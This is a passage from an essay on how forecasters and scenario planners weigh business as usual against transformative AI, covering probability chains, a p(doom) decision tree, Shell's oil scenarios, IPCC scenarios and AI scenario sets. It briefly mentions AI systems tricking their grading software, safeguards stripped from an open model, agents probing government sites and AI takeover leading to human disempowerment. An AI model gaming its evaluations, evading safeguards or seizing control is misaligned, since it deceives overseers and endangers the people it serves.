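The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain, which they estimate to perform 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. They think AGI could need up to ten thousand times more or less computation than that, or possibly an amount outside this range. They also estimate that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected its cost-efficiency to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years.

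Multiplying is correct if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. If the ten probabilities are equal, the product is 11% when each is 80%, and it exceeds 50% only when each is above 93%.

The usual objection is that people underestimate how closely the steps are connected. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is easy and a 70% chance that it is hard. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 40% chance. On its own, then, each step has a 55% chance, and multiplying ten of these together gives a 0.25% chance that all ten succeed. The real chance is about 10%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A forecaster who had seen five steps succeed should give the sixth an 88% chance.

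Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this. They say they assumed a world on its way to AGI, which builds chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does, but where governments are also more likely to regulate or go to war. So the formula has no error, but it is doubtful that anyone can imagine nine successes vividly enough to judge how likely the tenth is.

A chain also gives too low a result if people can avoid one of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general and do not assume any particular algorithm. That works for their question, since doing nearly all valuable work requires robots. It works less well for the question of whether business as usual will end, because AI that did most research and office work could transform the economy before cheap robots existed, and that would count as a failure in their chain.

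### The chain in 2026

Several of their supporting arguments look weaker now. For example, they wrote that GPT-4 had little ability to plan. METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that one model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The equivalent for GPT-4 was a few minutes.

They also expected spending to slow, and said that nobody would spend $1 trillion on one model by 2030. That may still prove right, but four companies planned to invest a total of $725 billion in 2026, though not in one model (Tom's Hardware, 2026: *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

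Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that investors did not believe in transformative AGI. In early 2023 investors valued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $4 billion, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that it should be worth about $10 trillion if it had even a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the value of transformative AGI for ten years. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was seeking funding at about a seventh of that $10 trillion valuation (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). OpenAI's valuation partly reflects ordinary revenue, but anyone who took the low valuations as evidence against AGI should now give that evidence much less weight.

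The later steps have changed less, and voluntary delay has become easier to imagine. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its newest systems until it had better safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). If a reader now gives the algorithms and fast learning 90% each, and running costs 50%, the total rises tenfold, but only to 4%. It reaches 10% if the reader also gives robots and chip production 80% each. Most of the disagreement would then be about factories and politics, and test scores would do little to resolve it.

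Whatever the right total is, subtracting it from 100% does not give the chance of business as usual. The remaining 99.6% includes every future in which war, a pandemic or a depression prevents transformative AGI, as well as those in which AGI exists but is too expensive to be transformative. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not equate this remainder with business as usual. They expect "stunning advancements" in AI by 2043 and consider transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

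### Continuity as an unexamined branch

Continuity can also be the branch of a tree that nobody follows any further. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start by asking whether transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, and call the probability p1. Their definition is stricter than Karnofsky's, since the AI must outperform people at every economically valuable task. If it arrives, they ask whether it takes over the most important decisions (p2), whether its goals conflict with human flourishing (p3), and, if they do not at first, whether it is unable to correct them when they go wrong later (p4). The tree has four outcomes:

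- More of the same: 1 − p1
- Faster growth without a takeover: p1 × (1 − p2)
- Cornucopia, meaning explosive growth that benefits people: p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × (1 − p4)
- Doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment: p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4)

Growiec and Prettner assign numbers to several well-known outlooks, though they stress that the numbers are their own illustrations, not the views of the people associated with those outlooks. The table shows the calculated figures for all four outcomes in some of their examples.

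| Their label | More of the same | Faster growth | Cornucopia | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing Ever Changes | 80% | 18% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Chances Are Slim | 10% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 84.6% |

An AI catastrophe has almost the same probability in two of these outlooks, but business as usual has a probability of 50% in one and zero in the other. Someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore a very poor guide to how likely they think business as usual is.

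Continuity gets 50% in "Radically Agnostic" only because its branch leaves the tree at the first question. Setting all four probabilities to 50% sounds like the most neutral choice, but equal weights on the four outcomes would give continuity 25%. It would also have fallen to 25% if Growiec and Prettner had first asked whether a catastrophe unrelated to AI would occur, and had given that 50% too. As the tree stands, a nuclear war in a world without transformative AI would count as continuity, because the tree tracks only the effects of AI.

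A forecaster could add the missing catastrophes to the list and subtract the probabilities of all the listed breaks from 100%. This tends to make continuity look too unlikely. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge the parts of an event separately, the total usually exceeds the probability they give to the whole. Breaks can also overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% each to transformation by AI and by biotechnology, and 10% each to nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and ecological collapse. Subtracting the total leaves 40% for continuity, but if the five are independent, the chance that none occurs is 53%.

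Leaving causes off the list has the opposite effect. Fox and Clemen connect their results to earlier research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When an analyst removes some of the branches, people move too little of their probability to the catch-all branch for other causes. If a list of futures has no catch-all for unnamed breaks, the probability of those breaks goes to continuity by default.

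### One story or many

Business as usual can also seem very unlikely because any detailed account of an uneventful century is very unlikely to be right. An account of the year 2100 might have the economy growing by 1.8% a year, the same countries as the largest powers, and the United Nations still meeting in New York. If it has 20 such details, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the whole account has about a 1% chance of being right.

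Business as usual can be probable even though every detailed account of it is improbable, because there are a great many such accounts. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a chance of about 1 in 10^30, but the chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads is about 96%. Business as usual is likewise a class of futures, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the futures in it. A detailed story about AI taking over the economy is just as improbable as a detailed business-as-usual story, and that does not count against transformative AI either. A fair comparison describes both at the same level of detail.

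The size of the business-as-usual class depends on how many things have to stay the same. If continuity requires 20 conditions to hold, and each has a 97% chance given the others, the chance that they all hold is 54%. DeBoer's bet with Alexander also carries the risk that one of many conditions will fail. A definition based only on growth between 0% and 5% would include many more futures, including some with institutions that nobody alive today would recognise.

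### Asking the question better

Measurable thresholds remove much of the ambiguity. For example, continuity until 2076 could mean that world output grows by an average of 0% to 5% a year in every decade and that no catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. Any other future counts as a break, and forecasters can classify breaks by which threshold the world crosses first, so that the categories don't overlap. Forecasters still have to estimate the probabilities, but those who use the same thresholds are estimating them for the same futures.

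It also helps to estimate each group of futures both directly and as a remainder. Suppose a forecaster, asked about each group separately, gives continuity 65% and the three breaks 20%, 15% and 15%. The breaks leave 50% for continuity, 15 percentage points below the direct estimate. Scaling all four numbers down to total 100% would hide this gap. The forecaster should first ask whether the questions about the breaks made them seem too vivid, or whether the question about continuity left some of them out. If neither explanation is convincing, "50% to 65%" is more honest than any single number. Asking how many of 1,000 possible worlds would fall into each group may reduce the gap, since Tversky and Koehler found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies.

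Trying several lists can give a rough measure of the bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a way to reduce it, using a model like the one above, in which a stated probability mixes real support with a prior. In that model, the equal share in any yes-or-no question is 50%, so every answer contains the same amount, w/2, that is unrelated to the forecaster's beliefs.

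Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance that growth will average between 0% and 5%. In separate yes-or-no questions, the same person gives 45% to the lower half of that range and 35% to the upper half. The halves add up to 80%, which is 15 points more than the forecaster gave the whole range. Each answer includes w/2 from the pull towards equal shares, so the two halves together include it twice and the whole range includes it once. That makes w/2 15% and w 30%. The underlying belief in growth of 0% to 5% is then (65 − 15)/0.7, or about 71%. This assumes that the pull is equally strong in every question, which the weaker and less consistent results in Ding and Feldman's replication give some reason to doubt.

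## Why do some scenario planners leave business as usual out?

Forecasters list futures to divide probability among them. Scenario planners often want to change how people think instead, so they may leave out a future they consider quite likely. The first scenario planners, however, put business as usual at the centre.

Herman Kahn began telling short stories about nuclear war in the late 1940s, as an analyst at RAND. The writer Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003). In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener started from a "surprise-free" projection, in which the long-term trends they had identified continued, and varied it to produce other futures. They used the projection as a fixed point for comparison and did not claim that it was likely, remarking that a future without surprises would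 itself be very surprising.

### The three miracles

Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, borrowed the idea of a surprise-free scenario from Kahn. He wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that such a scenario rarely comes true, but he thought every set needed one because managers who see nothing familiar find the exercise threatening and reject it.

Businesspeople at the time expected a calm decade. In a 1971 survey that Wack reprints, *Harvard Business Review*'s panel predicted that US inflation would average nearly 4.5% in the 1970s and that no recession would be worse than that of 1960–61. Prices rose by more than 7% a year, and the recession of 1973–75 was considerably worse. Shell's managers likewise expected to keep finding oil, building refineries and ordering tankers. The company's planning system, introduced in 1965, covered the next six years and was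 based on the assumption that business would continue as before.

Wack's first set, in 1971, had four scenarios, including a surprise-free one taken almost unchanged from the old system. The others varied obvious uncertainties, such as taxes and economic growth. Top managers had no objections to the scenarios but saw nothing to do in response. So the team asked what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves, but at the output Shell expected, it would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground might hold its value better than money in a bank. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. No country had both very large reserves and a pressing need for revenue. Yet demand was growing so fast that importers would need much more oil from these countries every year.

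In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, an oil shortage arrived in 1975. The second kept energy plentiful, and the team designed it to show managers how much their own expectations required. One of its scenarios, known as "three miracles", needed the following to happen together:

- Explorers find enough oil everywhere. Shell's own staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil region taken separately, but expected demand in 1985 required success in all of them.
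- Producing countries willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers, even when they have no use for the money.
- Nothing goes wrong. With no spare capacity left, a war, an accident or an unusual peak in demand would cause a shortage.

If there were five regions with independent prospects, the first miracle alone would have about a 0.2% chance. The prospects might not be independent, because better exploration methods could help in every region, but even if the regions always succeeded or failed together, the chance could not exceed 30%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply probabilities in the same way to argue against transformative AGI by 2043, whereas Wack's team used the method to argue against continuity.

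Planners have to check that every step in such a chain is necessary. The miracles would not have been needed if demand had grown more slowly, so Shell's team covered this possibility with another scenario, in which the economy grew slowly for about ten years. The team judged this implausible because a boom was beginning and voters would not accept rising unemployment. In a further scenario, the world muddled through. Wack admits that the team could not justify it rationally, but they kept it because the worst outcome doesn't always happen.

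By 1973 Shell's team had dropped the whole second family of scenarios. It now regarded the disruption as certain, with only the timing and severity in doubt, and made it the new surprise-free scenario. The planners left out business as usual because they thought it was close to impossible, so Shell is a poor precedent for planners who leave out a future they consider likely, although they often cite it.

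### What Shell did

The 1972 presentation persuaded Shell's top managers to adopt scenario planning more widely and to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. It had much less effect lower in the company. Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. He concluded that his team had to change how managers saw the world, and that a well-made document would not do this by itself.

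The team was blunter in its 1973 scenarios. It told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and shippers that their business would become a low-growth industry. It also advised Shell to leave more decisions to its national companies, because the shock would affect each country differently. The oil embargo came that October, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed.

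Kleiner writes that the planners had warned that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and that it reached $13 by 1975. He credits the scenarios with helping Shell prosper more than its rivals, because the company had already begun to economise. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, are more sceptical. Both had worked at Shell, one of them as a scenario planner, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the practice. They found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did, and they refer to the "mythology" around the 1973 crisis.

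Both accounts could be partly right. Shell may have predicted the crisis no better than its rivals but reacted faster once it began. Wack claims that the scenarios helped it do so, because managers from Finland to New Zealand already shared a description of what was happening. But Shell was also unusually decentralised before 1973, which would have helped it adapt anyway, and we cannot separate the two causes by looking at one company.

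### The official future

An organisation's "official future" is a term planners often use for the future it already assumes. Wilkinson and Kupers describe Shell's as a business-as-usual outlook that reflected optimism and a habit of seeing familiar patterns. Until 2005 Shell had two parent companies, two headquarters and a committee instead of a chief executive, so decisions depended on consensus. People rarely stated their shared view of the future, which made it hard to challenge.

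Planners have a reason to leave business as usual out even if it is likely. Managers can remember only a few scenarios, and this one would teach them little because they already know that future and their budgets assume it.

A comfortable scenario can also make it easier for readers to ignore an unwelcome one. Kleiner once prepared four futures for an internet company during the dot-com boom. Three described easy success, and in the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet businesses. He tried to make his clients take Gruel seriously, but they paid little attention to it and built up no reserves. He suggests that the company might otherwise have survived. This is one consultant's recollection of one client, but it illustrates why adding an unwelcome future to a set may not be enough to make clients prepare for it.

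The number of scenarios matters too. Shell's early sets had six or seven, which Wack later considered far too many. By the mid-1970s three was common, but managers were tempted to treat the middle one as the best guess. If the outer two are optimistic and pessimistic, the middle one is usually business as usual, so a manager who treats it as the best guess is again planning on a single forecast. From 1989 Shell normally produced two.

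Offering only two scenarios doesn't stop readers from planning for the middle if the two differ by a single number. Wack gives the example of oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, where a reader can plan for $30. Shell's two scenarios of 2013 were harder to average. In one, strong governments reshaped cities and transport. In the other, power was more widely spread and markets determined which fuels people used.

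Planners can go too far in this direction. In the 1980s Shell's top managers largely ignored its planners' scenarios, and one explanation is that the planners had stopped listening to what worried the managers. Wack compared the planners' task to feeding a goldfish, which has to be able to reach the bread.

### Forty climate scenarios and no best guess

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios running to 2100, produced with six computer models. It said that none of them was the most likely, "central" or "best-guess" scenario. It chose four "marker" scenarios to illustrate the main storylines, but described them as no more or less likely than the rest.

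None of the 40 included new climate policies, so all of them met that part of the panel's later definition of business as usual. But the team would not single one out. Researchers had widely used one of the panel's 1992 scenarios as a business-as-usual baseline, but present trends can continue in many ways over a century. The IPCC pointed out that small early differences in a fast-growing economy can become large by 2100. It also expected technological discontinuities during the century, which made a surprise-free path unlikely.

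The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001) that people need to know how likely warming is before they can decide how to respond to it. If the experts who built the scenarios would not estimate probabilities, he argued, readers with less knowledge would supply their own.

In its report, the IPCC called all its groups of scenarios "equally sound", which a reader could easily take to mean equally likely. The full report had seven groups, two of which relied heavily on fossil fuels. The IPCC merged these two in the summary for policymakers, leaving six groups. A reader who gave every group the same weight would therefore put the chance of a fossil-intensive future at 29% based on the full report, but 17% based on the summary.

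Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century, and emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make. They feared that presenting expert opinion as probability would hide the uncertainty.

Their reply explains why the experts' numbers would have been weak, but it does not answer Schneider's point that readers deciding how high to build a sea wall will use some probability, even if only implicitly. A rough estimate from the people who built the models would probably be better than one that depends on how an editor grouped the scenarios.

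Later events supported Schneider's prediction. In 2011 Keywan Riahi and colleagues described the RCP8.5 pathway as a scenario of "comparatively high" greenhouse gas emissions. Many researchers and journalists later presented it as business as usual. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the pathway required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had followed it to within 1%.

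The two sides assumed that different trends would continue. Cumulative emissions over 15 years can closely match a pathway even if the coal boom it assumes for later decades never comes. Labeling RCP8.5 "business as usual" had much the same effect as assigning it a high probability, which nobody had done.

### Leaving out the breaks instead

Most official scenario sets can be criticised for doing the opposite and leaving out everything except continuity. The IPCC's 2000 set excluded only what the IPCC called outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. *Excluded futures* (Raskin and Swart, 2020) calls this tendency "continuity bias" and cites the 2000 report, which Swart co-edited, as an example.

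Paul Raskin belonged to the Global Scenario Group, an international team formed in 1995. The group kept business as usual in its set and argued against relying on it. It sorted futures into three classes, each with two variants:

| Class | Variants |
|---|---|
| Conventional Worlds | Markets drive development, or governments reform it with sustainability policies |
| Barbarization | An authoritarian "fortress" world, or outright collapse |
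| Great Transitions | Small self-sufficient communities, or a new global civilisation with different values |

In Conventional Worlds scenarios, today's dominant values and economic patterns keep spreading. The class includes worlds that meet ambitious climate targets, as long as they do so through ordinary policy. Raskin and Swart think most official assessments consider only scenarios in this class. They blame political pressure to produce results that decision-makers will accept, and models fitted to gradual historical change. In the models behind emissions scenarios, for instance, severe climate damage cannot reduce the economic growth that drives emissions.

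These planners argue that breaks from business as usual are plausible and dangerous enough to plan for, but they do not say how probable a break is. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a recent example. The pandemic is weak evidence for their larger claim because the world economy returned to growth within about a year, as someone who expected a Conventional World would have predicted.

Keeping business as usual on the list has two practical advantages. First, each class of scenario leads to a different kind of action (gradual reform, preparation for emergencies, and deeper institutional change), and Raskin and Swart want people to pursue all three at once. Second, readers can see exactly what the group is arguing against. If business as usual were missing, they would have to guess whether the planners had rejected it or forgotten it.

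### An AI set that claims to have no business as usual

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI in July 2025. The centre's *The future of AI* says "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because existing AI is enough to transform society. The five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) range from a plateau to a rapid take-off driven by AI that improves itself, and each has two endings.

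The plateau comes close to business as usual. AI companies run out of good data, their systems learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In one ending, "A Bright Winter", shares in AI companies crash, but doctors and programmers keep using the tools, and the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. By 2029 people increasingly see AI as "just another tool". Karnofsky defined the business-as-usual world as one that changes at a pace people can keep up with, and "A Bright Winter" appears to meet that definition. The plateau's other ending is much harder to call normal, because a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, hackers use the unrestricted versions, and cyberattacks spread.

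The set excludes less than the slogan suggests. It has no future in which people adopt today's AI widely while work, culture and politics stay roughly as they are. It does include one in which AI stops improving much, "A Bright Winter", and economic growth could stay within its usual range in that scenario.

Events have not matched the plateau scenario so far. In that scenario, agents still struggle with long tasks and funding for data centres dries up by late 2026. METR's tests show agents completing far longer tasks than GPT-4 could, and the Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology companies' investment more than doubled from 2023 to 2025. A plateau could still come later, so this evidence counts more against the scenario's dates than against the idea of a plateau.

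The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose its scenarios by a method that can leave out a likely future. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It asked 20 outside experts for comments and decided not to assign likelihoods.

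The team openly left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Ruling out that pair of answers to two of the nine questions removes a quarter of all the combinations, though some of those would have failed other tests anyway. The exclusion is sensible for scenarios meant to help officials prepare, but someone who reads only the finished set could conclude that releasing powerful models usually ends badly, not knowing that the planners had removed many of the cases in which it does not.

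### Are existing systems enough?

The claim that current AI is enough to transform society does not depend on the choice of scenarios, so it can be tested separately. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* supports it with examples:

- Duolingo, a language-teaching company, told its teams to show that AI could not do a job before hiring a person.
- AI outperformed doctors at diagnosis.
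- Hollywood writers and actors went on strike, partly over AI.
- The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China.

These examples show that people are reacting to AI, but not that today's systems will transform society. Duolingo's rule is a statement of intent, and other companies may not follow it. Governments probably imposed the export controls as much because of what they expect of future systems as because of what current ones can do. The strikers won limits on how studios use AI, so the strikes are also an example of an institution slowing a change.

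The medical evidence is weaker than it sounds. The think tank cites a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored only about two percentage points higher than those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors without it. Access to a capable system therefore hardly changed the doctors' work, which is the gap between invention and adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

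The think tank also warns that many people underestimate how strongly society might resist AI. Strong resistance could itself disrupt politics, or it could keep AI out of hospitals and schools and leave them much as they are. If both outcomes count as transformation, hardly any evidence could count against the claim of transformation. The claim would be easier to test if it specified a change, such as AI raising unemployment by five percentage points. The team defined job loss this way but left it out of the nine main factors because it depends on the others.

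Existing AI will probably change some occupations a great deal even if it never improves, as it already has in software development. But Karnofsky's business-as-usual world is compatible with such changes. Computers transformed clerical work while the economy kept growing by a few percent a year.

### How the British government kept a slow scenario

"Slow Burn", one of the British government's scenarios of June 2026, is a direct counterexample. In it, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and is substantially more capable than today's, yet it adds very little to economic growth because people don't trust it, companies worry about legal liability, and organisations take a long time to change. The Government Office for Science suggests that if these obstacles persist, AI's economic legacy could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s. If it is plausible that more capable AI would add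 so little to growth, it is at least as plausible that today's AI would.

The set is based on one that the same office drew up in 2023 and published in 2025. For the earlier set, more than 70 experts helped identify five critical uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and who would control it. The team gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations whose outcomes did not fit together. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

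That vote limits what readers can infer about probabilities. Checking for consistency removes futures that could not happen, so the shortlist of 13 gives a little information about what is possible. But voting for diversity favours futures that differ from one another, however likely they are. If eight of the 13 had been versions of business as usual, the experts might still have chosen only one of them.

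For its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which made six uncertainties. Starting again with two outcomes for each would have produced 64 combinations. The office instead rewrote its five existing scenarios around the new evidence and added "Augmented Growth", in which AI brings a boom and creates many new jobs, to balance risks with opportunities. The earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, also included a future in which AI improved slowly.

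All five of the new scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can test their policies against them. Climate researchers leave new policy out of their baselines for the same reason. In that sense, policy continues as usual even in "Take-Off", the scenario in which AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The office does not estimate likelihoods, but it does forecast in its foreword that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. This is hard to reconcile with "Slow Burn", at least for the economy. An official who reads both might conclude that "Slow Burn" was included for completeness and can safely be ignored.

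The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has organised its AI trajectories to 2030 more simply, by whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The list includes continuity both in AI's present abilities (progress stalls) and in its rate of improvement (progress continues). But it describes the technology rather than the economy, and any of the first three trajectories could accompany ordinary economic growth.

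### Do scenarios change people's minds?

Some planners leave out a likely future because they expect the remaining scenarios to improve people's judgement. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who practise the method. Wilkinson and Kupers cite René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, who surveyed 77 large companies and found that formal foresight helped them notice change, respond to it and learn. But it is hard to tell from a survey whether foresight made companies more alert or whether alert companies were more likely to invest in it.

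Better evidence comes from experiments that Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, reported in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1993. He asked business students to give ranges for uncertain quantities and found that working with scenarios made their ranges wider. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. The experiments do not show that the students' central estimates became more accurate, or that managers would react the same way when their own budgets were at stake.

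In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues ran field experiments in which experts in freight transport judged long-term infrastructure investments before and after evaluating them in one or more scenarios. The exercise did not reliably make the experts less confident, but it did change what they favoured. They became keener on an investment if it proved useful in the scenario they had studied, and less keen if it did not. After working through several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

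Planners hope to see the preference for flexibility, but the other result should worry anyone who leaves business as usual out. If people judge an investment by how it performs in the futures they have just studied, a set of scenarios without continuity will lead them to undervalue whatever pays off when little changes. A set with only continuity will have the opposite effect, which is Raskin and Swart's complaint. The choice of scenarios therefore influences judgement even when nobody mentions probabilities.

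### When readers take the set for a forecast

The Centre for Future Generations is an example of how a teaching device turns into a forecast. Its analysis has the heading "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The summary of the scenarios repeats this and adds that there is no business-as-usual scenario. The headline of its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, goes further. The project had decided not to estimate probabilities, but "unlikely" and "impossible" are both claims about probability.

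The press release also says that every scenario examined involves significant transformation. But the planners selected the scenarios partly for their relevance to policy, rather than sampling possible futures at random. The agreement among the scenarios therefore mostly reflects that selection, and is weak evidence that transformation is likely.

Leaving out business as usual can greatly change a reader's estimates. Suppose a reader gives business as usual a 70% chance and divides the other 30% equally among five kinds of disruption, 6% each. If a planner presents only the five disruptions and the reader takes the set to be complete, the reader's estimate for each rises to 20%, more than three times what it was, although the reader has learned nothing about how likely any of them is.

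Leaving out business as usual is easier to defend in a workshop than in a public report. Shell's planners presented their scenarios to managers in long meetings, where they could correct misunderstandings, and they knew the managers already believed in business as usual. Shell began to publish shortened versions only in 1992. A think tank's scenarios go straight to journalists and officials, some of whom will read only the headline.

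Planners can often leave out business as usual, so that readers have to confront the disruption, without implying that business as usual is impossible. In 1973, Shell's team replaced it with two "phantom" scenarios, which the team openly described as illusions. The disruption came five years late in one, roughly the time Shell needed to build a new facility, and 15 years late in the other, roughly the time it needed to recover the facility's cost. Managers could then work out how much they would regret preparing for a crisis that did not come on time. Planners who expect AI to transform the economy by 2030 could likewise include one scenario in which the transformation arrives in 2035 and another in which it arrives in 2045.

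## How do forecasters now weigh continuity against transformative AI?

Most official economic projections have the economy continuing much as before, with a small boost from AI. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, but it expects the supply of workers to grow slowly because the population is ageing. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, CBO projects that AI will raise productivity by 0.1 percentage points between 2026 and 2036 and that the economy will grow by 1.8% a year, compared with the 3.0% the Trump administration expects. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation reports that CBO projects growth falling from 2.4% in 2026 to 1.5% over thirty years. Growth would average 1.7%, making the US economy about two-thirds larger in 2056 than it is now.

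Liu and McKibbin (2025) surveyed long-term projections for the world economy and found general agreement that growth in output per person will keep slowing in the coming decades, because of ageing, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. The studies agree closely about rich countries and much less about poor ones. Because they project a continued slowdown, steady growth of 2.5% a year would be better than expected.

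### Ranges for 2100 and 2300

Economists who estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, need to consider more than one path for economic growth. The gas stays in the air for centuries, and the damage depends on how rich people are when it occurs. These economists have therefore produced the most careful probabilistic projections of growth.

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares expert forecasts with a statistical analysis of past trends. Its median forecast is that world output per person will grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the median rate, people in 2100 would be about 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. They would be 2.4 times as rich if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times as rich if it were one standard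 deviation higher.

This distribution is wide, but it leaves almost no room for explosive growth. If output per person grew by 2% a year until 2080 and by 30% a year for the next twenty years, average growth over the whole period would be about 7.7%, five standard deviations above the median. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the chance of a result that high is one in several million.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, let the historical data determine the range. They used output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and filtered out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, which removes ordinary booms and recessions. In their model, the logarithm of a country's output per person is

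world trend + the country's position relative to that trend

In the model, the growth rate of the world trend can change lastingly, and countries move towards that trend very slowly, typically taking between 78 and 502 years to close half the gap. Its hundred-year paths are very uncertain, despite the large amount of data behind them. But the model assumes that the past century is a useful guide to the next one, and the world economy's growth rate never rose by anything close to tenfold between 1900 and 2017.

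Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, combined this model with the judgement of ten growth economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, *The Social Cost of Carbon*, 2021). It first asked the economists eleven questions with known answers, then gave more weight to those who had judged their own uncertainty well. In the combined forecast, average growth per person up to 2300 ranged from −0.6% a year at the 1st percentile to 4.4% at the 99th. Compounded over 280 years, those rates would leave income per person at between a fifth of today's level and about 170,000 times that level.

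Some simulated paths were still more extreme, and the team limited them. For each length of time, they looked up the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained. Over fifty years, the fastest was 7.0% a year, in Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008. For the longest periods, they used the economists' own extremes, −0.88% and 5.1%. Where a country's simulated output went past the looser of the two limits, they replaced it with that limit. This affected less than 1% of the values at each end.

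The limits rule out sustained explosive growth by construction, since thirteen years at 30% would use up all the growth allowed over fifty years. The team chose them because no country has ever grown so fast for so long, and because the most extreme paths implied an average income above $10 billion per person in 2300. The limits are sensible for pricing carbon, since people that rich would hardly notice climate damage. But they provide almost no evidence about transformative AI. The historical record cannot include growth that no country has yet had the means to achieve, so a forecaster who followed the same rule in 1700 would probably have excluded the industrial revolution.

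Rennert and colleagues meant their projections to replace government scenarios that carried no probabilities, and the projections are a clear improvement for that purpose. But "99th percentile" does not mean that the economists had considered transformative AI and given it less than a 1% chance.

### An AGI date is a date for something else

AI forecasters usually estimate when a machine will reach some level of ability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its expert panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does come by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every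 mainly non-physical occupation. Combining the experts' two answers gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Forecasts on the site Metaculus give much earlier dates. On its list of AGI questions in July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028, and about 1,900 predicted the "first general AI system" by October 2032. These dates are four years apart only because the two questions define "general AI" differently. Different definitions also explain part of the gap between Metaculus and the institute's panel, although the two groups probably disagree as well.

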